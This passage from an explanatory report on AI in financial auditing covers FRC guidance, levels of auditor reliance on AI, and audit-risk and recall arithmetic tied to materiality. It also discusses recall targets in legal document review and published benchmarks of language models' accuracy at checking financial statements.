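The auditor considers whether the selection as a whole fits what they know of the company, and decides any uncertain cases that the model refers to them. Nobody reviews the classifications one by one or routinely corrects the model's errors, so confidence in the tool depends mainly on its accuracy in testing. The FRC calls that accuracy a good proxy for how the tool will perform in use.

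The firm starts with the assurance it needs about revenue and subtracts what other procedures will provide. This procedure must supply the rest. The assurance it provides depends on how thoroughly the auditor tests the selected contracts and how well the tool finds the risky ones. The tool's effectiveness depends on whether the indicators signal risk, whether they are weighted correctly, how accurately the model extracts and evaluates the contract terms, and where the firm sets the threshold.

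A lower threshold can compensate for some of the model's errors. Suppose a refund right adds 3 points to a contract's score, a contingent payment adds 2, and the auditor tests every contract that scores at least 4. A contract with both terms scores 5, but if the model misses the contingent payment, it scores 3 and isn't tested. Lowering the threshold to 3 would include it, but the auditor would have to test more contracts. If the model misses both terms, perhaps because a scanned page was illegible, the contract scores zero, and only a threshold that selects every contract would include it.

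Test results are also a good proxy only if the client's contracts resemble those in the test. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody knows in advance how accurate an AI system will be on a new company's records, however well it did on other companies' data. The firm in the FRC's example reduces this problem by testing the tool on contracts from different sectors and telling teams which engagements it suits. Auditors must also stay alert for signs that the contracts the tool left out are riskier than expected, but this is a weak check because they are testing only the contracts it selected.

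### A ladder of reliance

The FRC's examples suggest four levels of auditor reliance on AI, though the FRC does not rank uses this way itself. The table shows where some typical filing-review tasks fall among these levels.

| Use of the output | What a person still does | If the output is wrong | Filing-review example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer to where to look | Reads the source and draws the conclusion from it | Wastes time, or misses a passage if they read only where the tool points | Finding the pages of a 10-K that discuss dependence on one supplier |
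| Draft to be checked | Compares the text with its sources and corrects it | Corrects the error if the check is good enough | Drafting a debt note from loan agreements, or a regulator's comment to a company |
| Selector of items to test | Examines only the selected items | Never sees a problem in the items left out | Choosing which of 500 filings get a full review |
| Evidence in itself | Relies on the output for a conclusion | Reaches a conclusion with faulty support | Confirming that the totals in the notes agree with the balance sheet, with no one repeating the check |

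The board-minutes tool is mainly a pointer, and the contract tool is a selector. A real example of a pointer is the web page version of the March guidance on the FRC's website, which the FRC used AI to convert from a PDF. The FRC warns on the page that no human has verified the conversion and refers readers to the PDF. The page is good enough for finding a passage, and readers who need the exact wording can check the PDF.

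The same task can belong on different rungs, depending on how the auditor checks the output. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists translation and matching documents to samples among current and potential uses. A tool's invoice matches are pointers if the auditor opens every matched invoice, but evidence if the auditor accepts the matches without opening the invoices. The FRC also describes a tool that translates documents for the auditor to review. But an auditor who cannot read the original language cannot check the translation against the original, and so relies on it as evidence rather than as a draft.

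An auditor who mistakes a lease summary for a summary of the whole contract misuses it by moving it up the ladder to a use no one has tested. A firm can guard against this by recording each tool's approved use. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, similarly advises firms to keep an inventory of their AI applications and classify each by function and level of reliance.

Reporting companies can make the same distinction. The accounting firm Crowe's *AI for ICFR* separates AI that only makes staff more productive from AI whose output management relies on in a control, or as evidence that a control works. Auditors need to know which kind a client uses. In October, the American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid advising them to determine early in an engagement how far the company relies on AI, including indirectly through functions outside accounting, according to *AICPA issues two-part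 AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

An AI tool must meet the highest standard when its output will stand alone as evidence. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests AI systems on this kind of work. Each system receives the assessed risks and the audit plan, and must then evaluate the evidence, carry out the assigned procedures and reach a documented conclusion. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) notes that evidence is stronger if it comes from independent sources. Two runs of one model on the same invoice are not independent, so their agreement would not corroborate the result, even if the system did this work well.

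### Can a tool that makes errors lower audit risk?

Under the guidance, a firm may accept a higher risk of deficient output from an AI-enabled procedure if the procedure would reduce audit risk much more than the alternatives when its output is sound. The expected audit risk must still be lower overall.

Existing procedures leave room for improvement. Samples can be small. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a study of non-financial audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, quotes reports in which the audit firm EY gave 25 items as an example of a sample from a population of more than 250. People also make mistakes with the items they examine, and *Frontiers in FinTech* cites 1995 research on the limits of auditors' consistency checking under time pressure.

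In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026) used a model to extract the balance, minimum payment and due date from 500 credit card statements, then compared these with the company's internal records. The comparison flagged six possible discrepancies, and auditors confirmed all six. The paper gives 0.5% as an example of a manual sample, which here would be two or three statements. If the six discrepancies were in different statements, a random sample of three would have had less than a 4% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 25 would have had about a 27% chance.

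This was an easy test for the model, because the statements came from one issuer and largely followed one template. Auditors checked only 20 by hand, but a misread figure would normally have differed from the internal records and raised a false alarm. There were no false alarms, so the model probably made few errors on the other 480 either. Its confidence scores were too low, averaging 0.78 although almost every answer was right. A firm that sent all low-scoring answers to a person would have had many correct answers checked unnecessarily.

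Audit risk concerns material misstatement, so finding more discrepancies does not necessarily lower it. Six small errors among 500 statements may not matter to the accounts. If 50 of the 500 were wrong, even a sample of 25 would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. Reading every item therefore helps most when a material misstatement is confined to a few items, such as large contracts with unusual terms.

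The comparison also depends on whether the tool's errors are related. Suppose a tool finds 80% of problems, and six contracts each contain one. If its misses are independent, it has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of missing all six. If all six contracts use the same unfamiliar wording for a refund right, it may well miss them all. A random sample is small, but a contract with unfamiliar wording is as likely to be picked as any other.

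Shekhar and colleagues, with funding from the audit firm PwC, combined the two approaches. Their method estimates what share of the total recorded value is misstated. If π(i) is transaction i's share of the total and f(i) is the misstated fraction of that transaction, the quantity to estimate is

m* = Σ π(i) f(i).

The auditor wants a range no wider than ε that contains m* with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If both are set at 0.05, the range is at most five percentage points wide and the confidence is at least 95%. The auditor draws transactions at random, with larger ones more likely to be drawn, checks each by hand, and narrows the range until it is small enough. An AI system's predictions of f(i) enter the estimate as a correction that averages zero, so bad predictions cannot bias it. The method uses the transactions already checked to set the correction's weight, which is small when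 the predictions are useless. Good predictions let the auditor stop sooner, and the guarantee holds regardless of their quality. The evidence that predictions reduce the amount of checking comes from simulations, not real audits.

The FRC's contract tool offers no such guarantee, because a contract that scores below the threshold can never be selected. A firm could also review a random sample of these low-scoring contracts to estimate how much the tool was missing on that client.

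The FRC's claim can be true, but a firm has to show that it holds for a particular tool and task. That may be difficult, since the FRC acknowledges in the same guidance that it may be impossible to compare the persuasiveness of AI-enabled and traditional procedures quantitatively. A firm can get some evidence by running both procedures in full on the same engagements during a pilot and checking what each one misses.

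### What practitioners thought of the guidance

ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) collected three specialists' reactions to the guidance. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's Technology Faculty Board, found the three risk categories a useful starting point and thought misuse the trickiest, because staff need training in scepticism as well as in the software. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, praised the worked examples. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK advised frontline auditors to concentrate on those examples, because some readers had found the guidance dense. His view was not independent, since he had served on the FRC working group that contributed to the guidance.

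Clark was disappointed that the guidance gave automation bias only a single paragraph. The guidance mentions it in several places, but only in passing. It tells firms to train staff in strategies for avoiding the bias but doesn't describe any, so the complaint is fair. Automation bias matters most for tools like the board-minutes summary, where the firm accepts more errors because it expects a person to catch them.

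Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, since most AI tools in audits are features added to existing products. Pay pointed out that smaller firms lack the specialist technology and methodology teams that the guidance assumes, and depend heavily on outside suppliers. The FRC wrote the guidance mainly for central teams at audit firms, with a working group that includes eight of those firms. A small practice can still ask what would happen if a wrong answer went unnoticed, but it may have to rely on the vendor to say how often that is likely to happen.

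The FRC issued further guidance in November, this time on how firms can stay independent of their clients when using AI and other technology (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs plans to expand its practice aid with more detail on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, according to Bacudo.

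## Setting the accuracy an answer must reach

Once a firm knows how its auditors will use a tool's answers, it can estimate how many wrong answers it can accept in an audit. For work on the financial statements, the firm starts from an amount of money, usually performance materiality, and works back to the recall the tool needs. The arithmetic is simple, but its assumptions fail in several common situations.

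### The audit risk model

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) describes three risks that together determine audit risk. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent the misstatement or detect it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures fail to detect it too. Auditors often write the relationship as a multiplication:

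audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5% for revenue. The auditor sets inherent risk at 100% because the contracts are complicated, and expects the company's controls to catch a material misstatement about half the time. Detection risk can then be at most 10%, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the controls were useless, detection risk could be at most 5%.

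The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, splits detection risk into two parts. The first is the risk that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's revenue with last year's, and other related tests miss a misstatement. The second is the risk that detailed tests of individual items miss it. If the first risk is 30% in the example above, the second can be as high as 33%. The PCAOB warns that the model is not a complete formula, and the auditor has to set every input by judgment.

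A tool's misses affect different parts of the audit risk model depending on who uses it. They increase detection risk if the auditor uses the tool to find misstatements, and control risk if the company uses it to check its own contracts. A language model that drafts the company's accounts can also create new misstatements, which increases inherent risk.

Detection risk is the chance that the contracts a model misses add up to a material misstatement. Recall measures only the share of contracts found, so a recall of 90% does not mean a detection risk of 10%.

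Tools that read every contract also remove what AS 2315 calls sampling risk, the risk that a sample is unlike the whole population. Nonsampling risk, which includes an auditor reading a document and failing to recognise the misstatement in it, remains and then matters most. The PCAOB's formula assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible, since good planning and supervision can make it negligible. A firm can't assume this about a language model, so it has to include the tool's misses in the calculation.

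### Working back from performance materiality

Suppose a company has 2,000 sales contracts and applied the wrong revenue treatment to 100 of them. Each of these that the auditor misses leaves revenue overstated by £40,000. Performance materiality is £500,000. The auditor reads only the contracts that a tool flags as suspicious, and always judges them correctly.

With 95% recall, the tool finds 95 of the 100 contracts and misses 5, which leaves a misstatement of £200,000. With a false positive rate of 10%, it also raises 190 false alarms among the 1,900 ordinary contracts. It therefore flags 285 contracts, so its precision is 33%. At 20 minutes per contract, the auditor needs 95 hours to read the flagged contracts, compared with 667 hours for all 2,000.

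With 80% recall, the tool misses 20 contracts, and the misstatement of £800,000 is well above performance materiality. The break-even point is 12.5 misses, or a recall of 87.5%. In general,

break-even recall = 1 − M ÷ (N × d)

where M is the misstatement the auditor can tolerate, N is the number of problem contracts and d is the misstatement each miss causes. The auditor doesn't know N in advance and has to estimate it, perhaps from earlier audits or a random sample. If there were 200 problem contracts instead of 100, break-even recall would rise to about 94%.

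Break-even recall is too low a target for two reasons. First, it lets this tool's misses use up the whole £500,000, but the auditor will probably miss some other misstatements too. Reserving £200,000 for those leaves £300,000 for the tool's misses and raises break-even recall to 92.5%. Second, the calculation uses the average number of misses, and a tool can do worse than its average on a particular client. The table shows the chance of exceeding each limit if the tool's misses are independent.

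| Recall | Average misses | Average misstatement | Chance of exceeding £500,000 | Chance of exceeding £300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | £800,000 | 97% | over 99% |
| 87.5% | 12.5 | £500,000 | 48% | 94% |
| 92.5% | 7.5 | £300,000 | 4% | 48% |
| 95% | 5 | £200,000 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 96% | 4 | £160,000 | under 0.1% | 5% |

At break-even recall, the misses exceed the limit almost half the time. For an auditor who can accept a 10% detection risk and has £300,000 to spare, 95% recall is slightly too low and 96% is enough.

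### Large contracts, shared causes and fraud

The example gives every problem contract the same value. Suppose instead that one of them would misstate revenue by £2 million. A tool with 95% recall has a 5% chance of missing that contract, which would leave a misstatement four times performance materiality. Under AS 2315, auditors should consider individually examining any item whose misstatement could by itself reach "tolerable misstatement", the PCAOB's account-level counterpart of performance materiality. The auditor should therefore read the largest contracts and use the tool for the rest.

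The table also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose all 100 contracts contain the same unusual clause, and the tool has a 5% chance of not recognising it. The tool still misses five contracts on average, and tests across many clients would still show 95% recall. But on any one client it finds either all 100 or none. The chance of a £4 million misstatement is then 5%, whereas the table gives only a 0.1% chance of exceeding £500,000 at the same recall.

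Fraud is harder to allow for, because firms usually measure recall on contracts written by people who were not trying to hide anything. A sales director might give a customer a secret right of return in a side letter that never reaches the contract folder. Even perfect recall on the folder would not reveal it. AS 2315 similarly notes that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for side letters, the auditor needs a different procedure, such as asking customers directly to confirm their terms.

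### Why 5% is not a safe harbour

The £500,000 limit depends on a materiality figure that auditors often calculate as a percentage of profit. Some companies and auditors once treated any misstatement below 5% as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as self-dealing by senior managers. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999) rejected that practice. It gives the staff's interpretation and is not a Commission rule.

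SAB 99 considers a company whose misstatements together overstate net income by 4%. Management and the auditor conclude that this is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff disagreed with that reasoning. They accepted a percentage as a first step, but wrote that relying on one exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small misstatement may be material if, for example, it:

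- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations or a change in the trend of earnings;
- turns a loss into a profit;
- affects whether the company complies with a loan agreement or a regulation;
- increases managers' pay, for instance by triggering a bonus;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

In the contract example, 95% recall leaves revenue overstated by £200,000. Suppose this overstates profit by the same amount, and the company appears to have beaten analysts' forecasts by £100,000. Its true profit was then £100,000 below the forecasts, so the misstatement may be material even though it is well under the auditor's limit.

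SAB 99 also restricts netting, the practice of setting one error against another. A material overstatement of revenue is still a problem even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit correct. A firm therefore can't excuse a tool's revenue errors by pointing to cost errors that offset them. No one should assume that a small misstatement is immaterial if managers made it deliberately.

Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that experts, including the bulletin's architect, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, told an SEC advisory committee in 2024 that the bulletin's guidance did not need to change.

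For some disclosures, a recall target based on money is little use. The FRC's materiality standard requires auditors to set lower limits for particular items if smaller misstatements could influence readers, and gives related-party transactions and a drug company's research costs as examples. Under the standard, narrative disclosures can matter too, such as a bank's description of its liquidity risk. A missed contract with a director's family business may be material even if it is worth only £10,000. The FRC accepts that it is not practicable for auditors to design procedures that detect every misstatement that is material only because of its nature. But a firm can list the most likely kinds in advance, test the tool on them separately, and have a person read every contract that might involve one.

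### Who bears the cost of a miss or a false alarm

The tool with 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate classifies 1,805 of the 2,000 contracts correctly, an accuracy of 90%. A second tool with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate classifies 1,942 correctly, or 97%. The second tool scores higher because most of the contracts are ordinary, but it leaves a misstatement of £800,000, compared with £200,000 for the first.

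Recall can also mislead if nobody checks for false alarms. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested language models on 43 clean and 62 faulty sets of financial statements, and nine of the fourteen complete runs flagged at least 95% of the clean sets as faulty.

An auditor should prefer the first tool. AS 2315 explains that wrongly concluding that a balance is misstated makes an audit less efficient, because further work would ordinarily correct the mistake. Wrongly accepting a misstated balance makes the audit less effective. The first tool raises 152 more false alarms than the second, and reading them takes about 51 hours, but the auditor finds another £600,000 of misstatement.

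A regulator with few staff might reasonably choose the second tool. Suppose the 2,000 documents are filings, 100 of them have a disclosure problem, and staff have time to follow up only 100 flags. The first tool produces 285 flags, and staff who check 100 of them at random will find about 33 problems. The second produces 118 flags, and checking 100 of those at random would find about 68. Staff would find about twice as many problems with the tool that has lower recall, because they could not follow up all of the first tool's flags. The first tool would do better if it could rank its flags reliably.

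US law also requires public companies to keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and SAB 99 explains that this duty does not depend on materiality. Insignificant errors from routine systems generally do not breach it, and companies need not spend heavily to correct small mistakes. But failing to correct a known error is unlikely to be reasonable if correcting it costs little. A company that learns its tool missed five contracts should therefore normally correct its records, even though £200,000 is below the auditor's limit.

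### Many figures and one reviewer

A document with many figures can have a good chance of containing an error even when each figure is very likely to be right. Suppose a model drafts a debt note with 20 figures, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so roughly one such note in five would contain an error. To make 95% of the notes completely correct, the model would need to get about 99.7% of the figures right. With 200 figures at 99% each, only about 13% of documents would have no errors.

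Real errors are often related. If the model reads a column from the wrong year, many figures in one note will be wrong while other notes are unaffected. More notes are free of errors than the calculation predicts, but the faulty ones contain more errors. In an agentic system, an early mistake can also grow as later steps build on it, which the FRC calls amplification risk. For example, a wrong contract date could put revenue in the wrong year, change the growth rate, and lead the system to skip a test it would otherwise have performed.

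Human review reduces the errors that reach the final document. The errors that remain are the residual error:

residual error = tool error rate × (1 − reviewer detection rate)

If a tool gets 4% of figures wrong and reviewers catch 75% of those errors, the residual error is 4% × 25%, or 1%. This matches the 99% reliability assumed for the debt note, so about one note in five would still contain an error after review. A firm can also use the formula to set the tool's maximum error rate. If it can accept a residual error of 0.5% and its reviewers catch 75% of errors, the tool can get at most 2% of figures wrong.

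The reviewer detection rate must be the rate for the kind of error being estimated. In the contract example, the auditor reads only flagged contracts, so the detection rate for missed contracts is zero, however careful the auditor is, and the residual error is the tool's full 5% miss rate. The detection rate can also fall when the tool improves, because reviewers who rarely see an error may check less carefully. A firm that halves its tool's error rate may therefore not halve the residual error, and it needs to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch with the new tool.

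### Fixed numbers or professional judgment

Accountants had a similar argument over materiality long before language models. SAB 99 recounts that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, considered numerical guides to materiality and rejected them as a general approach. The Board held that no general standard could account for everything that goes into an experienced person's judgment. But it noted a study that found a lack of uniformity in auditors' materiality judgments, which is the main argument for a fixed number. Without one, two partners who see the same test results may disagree about whether a tool is good enough.

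Setting a numerical target beforehand also helps a firm resist the temptation, after a year spent building a tool, to decide that whatever recall it achieved is sufficient.

The auditing standard AS 2315 gives example percentages for how often a company's control may fail before the auditor has to rely on it less. An auditor who relies heavily on the control and does no other tests of it might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less. With less reliance or more tests, 10% or more might be reasonable. These figures could be a starting point for judging a tool that a company uses as a control.

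They are a poor guide for a tool that searches for misstatements. A payment without the required approval may still be proper, so a control that fails 5% of the time normally produces misstatements less than 5% of the time. In the contract example, by contrast, every miss is a misstatement. AS 2315 also warns that risk levels from other fields are not necessarily relevant to auditing, because an audit combines many related tests.

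The FRC leaves the tolerance for errors to judgment, partly because, it says, tests of a model's output are often qualitative. For instance, a count of omissions from board minutes would give a missing lawsuit the same weight as a missing change of meeting room. In the FRC's contract-selection example, the firm compares the tool with its other ways of choosing risky items, then adjusts for the errors it found in testing.

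The best approach is for a firm to derive its own minimum accuracy for each use and write it down before seeing the test results. The firm should still be free to reject a tool that passes, for example because its few misses were all related-party contracts. Showing that a tool meets the minimum is a separate task that requires a large enough test sample.

### Recall targets in court-supervised document review

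Lawyers have more than a decade of experience measuring recall, the share of relevant documents that a review finds. In US civil lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large case can involve millions of documents. In technology-assisted review, software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts which others are relevant.

US courts have accepted computer-assisted document review without adopting a general recall target. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale SA*, the judge quoted a 2012 ruling, apparently the first to approve such review, which cautioned that the same procedure might not suit every future case. LexBlog's *EDRM's TAR Guidelines* (2019) explains that no recall rate is objectively acceptable and that the test is whether the process was reasonable and proportionate. That depends on how much more relevant information further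 review would find and what it would cost. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports that in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the court required the parties to disclose recall but declined to set a percentage. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

The parties therefore often negotiate the accuracy required. The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018) required the parties to try in good faith to resolve disagreements about recall and validation, then take any that remained to a special master, a person appointed by the court to handle such matters. The law firm Sidley reported that in a 2024 dispute between authors and OpenAI, the parties disagreed about which measure to use and how precise the sampling should be. One side proposed 98% confidence with a margin of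 error of two percentage points, and the other proposed 95% with a margin of five.

The competing measures in that dispute were recall and elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Elusion can make a poor tool look good when relevant documents are rare. In the contract example, 95% recall gives an elusion rate of 0.3%, while 80% recall gives 1.2%. Both rates are small, but the second represents £800,000. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that checking only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have reviewed.

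Grossman noted in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (2021) that no recognised body had set standards for these tools or certified any by January 2021. But document review is easier to measure than most legal work with AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives three reasons: the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard the process must meet is a rate.

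Selecting contracts for an audit shares the first two features but not the third, because the auditor has to control the amount of misstatement, and the same recall may leave £20,000 or £2 million undiscovered. A court's acceptance of a recall figure as proportionate is therefore no evidence that it would be enough for an audit. Drafting a disclosure lacks even the first feature, because the model produces new text.

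### A fair comparison with human error

People have often not had to pass the tests they require of software. Bauer (2018) writes that courts used to assume manual document review was accurate unless the other side could show a deficiency, while lawyers who used software had to validate their results statistically. At least one court then proposed validating manual review statistically as well.

The two are hard to compare fairly. In 2026 Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool achieved 88% recall on documents from opioid litigation, against 64% for an older machine-learning process. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the 64% included only documents that both the older software and a team of contract lawyers had marked as relevant, whereas the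 88% included everything the AI tool had selected, without review by lawyers.

An expert had reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones, which served as the answer key. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, so their review limited the score of any tool used before it. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both tools, recall was about 60% for the AI and 64% for the older software. Without those decisions, recall was 88% and 97%, although the older process had required people to review 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman developed other machine-learning methods that they recommend in the same paper, so they have an interest in the result, but their objection to the original comparison is sound.

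The answer key also depended on the reviewers' judgment. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers had marked as relevant. Cormack and Grossman measured agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers marked as relevant by the number that at least one did. In earlier studies, different professional reviewers scored between 0.16 and 0.35 on this measure, and one expert who judged the same documents twice scored only 0.60 to 0.81.

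Disagreement among accountants limits how high a firm can usefully set a threshold for questions that require judgment. If experienced accountants agree about a type of contract only 90% of the time, a test that uses one accountant's answers can't show that a tool is 99% accurate. The firm could ask several accountants to settle the disputed answers first, or accept any answer that a competent accountant could defend. For clear facts, such as whether a contract mentions a refund, people should agree far more often, so a higher threshold makes sense.

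Without the tool, auditors often check only a sample. A random sample of 60 of the 2,000 contracts would include about three of the 100 problem contracts, a recall of only 3%. But auditors use a sample to estimate the total misstatement. If they found three errors of £40,000 each in 3% of the contracts, they would estimate a total of £4 million, which is correct in this example, and would know that revenue needed much more work. The sample would have about a 4% chance of containing no problem contracts. Comparing the tool's 95% recall with the sample's 3% would therefore greatly overstate the tool's advantage. A firm that pilots both procedures should compare how often each leaves the auditor with the wrong conclusion about revenue.

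A tool that does better than people may still not be accurate enough. Suppose experienced auditors reading all 2,000 contracts would find 90 of the 100 problem contracts, and the tool would find 95. Both fall short of the 96% that the auditor needed after reserving £200,000 for other misstatements. The firm could still adopt the tool, but it would have to get the remaining assurance from other tests of revenue, as it would if people had read the contracts.

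## What published tests show about model accuracy

The auditor in the contract example needed a tool that finds 96% of the problem contracts. To see whether such a tool exists, a firm will probably look first at benchmarks, which are published tests that give several models the same questions and compare their answers with a key. Most financial benchmarks use public filings, because clients' ledgers and contracts are confidential. Most also report results for older models, so a low score shows how those models failed, but current models may score higher.

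### Answering questions about filings

In 2023, Islam and colleagues released FinanceBench, a set of 10,231 questions about listed companies. According to Panda, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, answered incorrectly or not at all on 81% of the questions it was tested on, even though it could retrieve passages from the documents. The 81% figure doesn't separate wrong answers, which may end up in the audit file, from refusals, after which the auditor has to spend time looking up the answer.

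GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but researchers still use the FinanceBench questions. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) tests a system of several cooperating agents on FinanceBench and five other question sets. The system's developers wrote one of those five, a set of 114 questions that require finer distinctions, such as matching a figure to the right period or working out which entity it covers.

By late 2026, researchers were also testing agents on longer assignments. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), from NashNova Research, gave agents 230 real financial tasks, many without a single right answer, and graded the results against criteria written for each task. Quality scores fell from 89.44 for looking up a fact to 79.18 for the most complex tasks. These scores cannot be compared with FinanceBench's 81% failure rate because they are grades, not percentages of correct answers. The agents had trouble comparing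 financial data on a consistent basis, explaining how events affect a company's profits, and justifying their conclusions. Auditors need consistent comparisons when, for example, a company has bought a subsidiary whose sales are included in this year's revenue but not last year's.

*AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as a hallucination only if it appears nowhere in the agent's record of its work and outside evidence refutes it. Auditors need a stricter test, because an unsupported claim is a problem in an audit file even if nobody can disprove it.

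### Finding a wrong figure in financial statements

FinVerBench, which Panda published in May 2026, tests whether a model can tell consistent financial statements from faulty ones. It uses XBRL data from the 10-Ks of 43 large US companies. Each case consists of a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. In the faulty cases, a program has changed one figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. As a result, the parts of a total may no longer add up, or net income may differ between the income statement and the cash flow statement.

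The full set has 1,985 cases. Panda ran the language models on a smaller set of 105, with 43 clean and 62 faulty. The table also includes an ordinary program that checks fixed accounting rules.

| System | Faulty statements found | Clean statements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Rule-based program | 52% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
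| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

The seven models in the last row flagged every case, so their accuracy of 59% only reflects the share of cases that were faulty.

Panda examined all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had correctly calculated a difference but misunderstood it. The test statements were abbreviated. Cisco's, for example, showed cash, receivables and inventory worth $18.2 billion, but total current assets of $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 treated the $16.8 billion gap as an error, when it consisted of assets the statement did not list, such as prepaid expenses.

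The prompt made this mistake more likely because its checklist included checking that cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, although many companies have other current assets too. Panda also wrote a version of the prompt that warns models about missing lines, but left a comparison across models for later work. The false positive rates therefore apply to one prompt used on abbreviated statements, and a model reading a complete 10-K might do much better. But audit tools often work from extracts, including passages that a retrieval system selects, and a model could make the same mistake with those.

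Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also needs qualifying because the altered figures were not rounded. Changing $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Some of the model's explanations mentioned the odd decimals. When Panda rounded the altered figures as a real company would, Claude Sonnet 4 found 49 of the 62 errors (79%), still with no false alarms. Qwen's recall fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. There are no results with rounded figures for the other models.

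### What a simple program can do

The rule-based program checks 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. On the full set it found 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of the arithmetic errors and 14% of the year-to-year inconsistencies. At the strictest setting, the size of an error had almost no effect on whether the program caught it, because detection depended on whether the program had a rule for that figure.

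The program raised no false alarms partly because Panda chose relationships that hold exactly in the clean data. When it checked 30 relationships, including some that involved missing lines, it found every error but also flagged every clean statement. Arithmetic alone can't show whether a total is wrong if the statement leaves out part of it, and the language models had run into the same difficulty.

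A firm can still use such a program to check relationships that must always hold, because it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. A language model is more useful for the remaining differences, some of which have a legitimate explanation elsewhere in the filing.

FinVerBench also has only 43 clean cases, so a tool that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 8%. The program made one random change per case, whereas a fraudster might change several figures so that they still agree. Panda told the three GPT-5 models not to use tools and argues, probably correctly, that a calculator would not have helped because the arithmetic was already right. But a tool that opened the original filing could have helped a great deal, because the missing lines are there.

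The results also show that a newer model is not always better at a particular task. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged every clean statement. A firm therefore needs to repeat its tests even when a supplier calls a new model an upgrade.

### Explaining an error and citing the rule

An auditor who finds a wrong figure must also work out what caused it and which accounting rule it breaks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, tested these steps separately. They took 371 financial statements from large companies and had GPT-4 invent transactions that would produce the reported figures. GPT-4 then introduced four kinds of error: a missing row, an extra row, a wrong amount, or an item in the wrong category, and people checked the results.

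The models under test received the statement and the transactions. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

| Step | Statements with one error | Statements with several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that something is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 90% | 75% |
| Find the wrong row | 74% | 59% |
| Put the right accounting standard first | 26% | 19% |
| Include the right standard in the top five | 52% | 40% |
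| Succeed at every step | 4% | 3% |

GPT-4 also labelled every correct statement as correct, as did the weaker GPT-3.5, which suggests this step was easy. Each model could compare the figures with the transactions behind them, so the task did not require guessing what a missing line contained. The invented transactions were also few and tidy compared with a real company's ledger.

The 4% overall success rate makes the models look worse than they are, because success required both citing the right standard and producing a corrected table almost identical to the answer key. But the models were much worse at citing standards than at finding errors, which matters because an auditor has to support a finding. An accountant who receives a correct warning with the wrong standard attached may waste time on the wrong question or dismiss the warning.

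Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both far behind current models. The benchmark is still a useful pattern for a firm's own tests, because it showed a weakness in the later steps that a single score for error detection would not have revealed.

### Errors in prose, and a comparison with people

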